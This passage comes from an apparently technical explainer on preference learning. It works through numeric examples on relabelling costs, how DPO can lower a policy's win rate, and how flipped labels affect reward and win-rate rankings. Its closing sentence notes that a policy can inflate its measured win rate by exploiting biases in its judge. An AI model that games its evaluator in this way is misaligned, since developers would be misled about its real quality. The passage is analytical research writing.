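Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and one is a point better, but early labels favoured the other and the policy now produces the better one only 1 percent of the time. Of 1,000 new pairs sampled from the policy, about 20 will compare the two responses. It takes about 15 clean labels on such pairs to be fairly confident which response is better, or about 48 labels if 20 percent are flipped. The developer would therefore need to sample roughly 750 new pairs if the labels are clean, or 2,400 if they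 are noisy. If the policy still produced both responses equally often, about 30 pairs with clean labels or 100 with noisy ones would be enough.

Most of the proofs for fixed datasets assume that comparisons are independent, and this dependence between rounds breaks that assumption. Weng and colleagues' bounds cover a policy that collects its own comparisons, but only for specially designed algorithms. New rounds also don't remove a bias that all the judges share, or the drift in fitted scores that flipped labels can cause.

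### Win rate as a target

Theorists could try to predict the win rate instead of the pairwise error. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that the win rate is the only measure of a policy that follows from preference data without further assumptions. They require the measure to increase with the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response when there is one prompt and one response per side, and to weight each case by how often it occurs when there are many. They prove that only win rates against some chosen competitor meet both conditions, counting those that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability.

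Pairwise error fails the second condition because it counts pairs that the policy may almost never produce. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B 45 percent of the time each and C 10 percent of the time. Judges prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and either one to C 90 percent of the time. The training data compare only A with B. If DPO moves the policy to 20 percent A, 10 percent B and 70 percent C, the policy ranks A above B correctly and the DPO loss can fall, but the policy's win rate against the reference drops from 50 to 27 percent.

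Random flips can change which of two policies has the higher average reward, but not which has the higher win rate, because they shrink every win rate's distance from one half by the same factor. Suppose policy 1 beats a competitor 90 percent of the time on each of two equally common prompts, while policy 2 wins 99 percent of the time on one and 60 percent on the other. Policy 1 has the higher win rate, with or without flips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, policy 2 has the higher average reward advantage, 2.50 against 2.20. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the estimated advantages become 0.80 for policy 2 and 1.05 for policy 1.

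Zhang and Ranganath found that methods which directly maximise win rate did worse than theory would suggest, because training often failed to reach a good solution. How well training optimised the objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They suggest that developers who use DPO should at least use win rate to choose among saved versions of the policy.

The win rate also does not measure how bad the losing responses are. A policy that loses 2 percent of its comparisons because its answers are slightly dull has the same win rate as one that loses 2 percent because it recommends dangerous drug doses. A policy can also raise its measured win rate by exploiting any bias in the judge.
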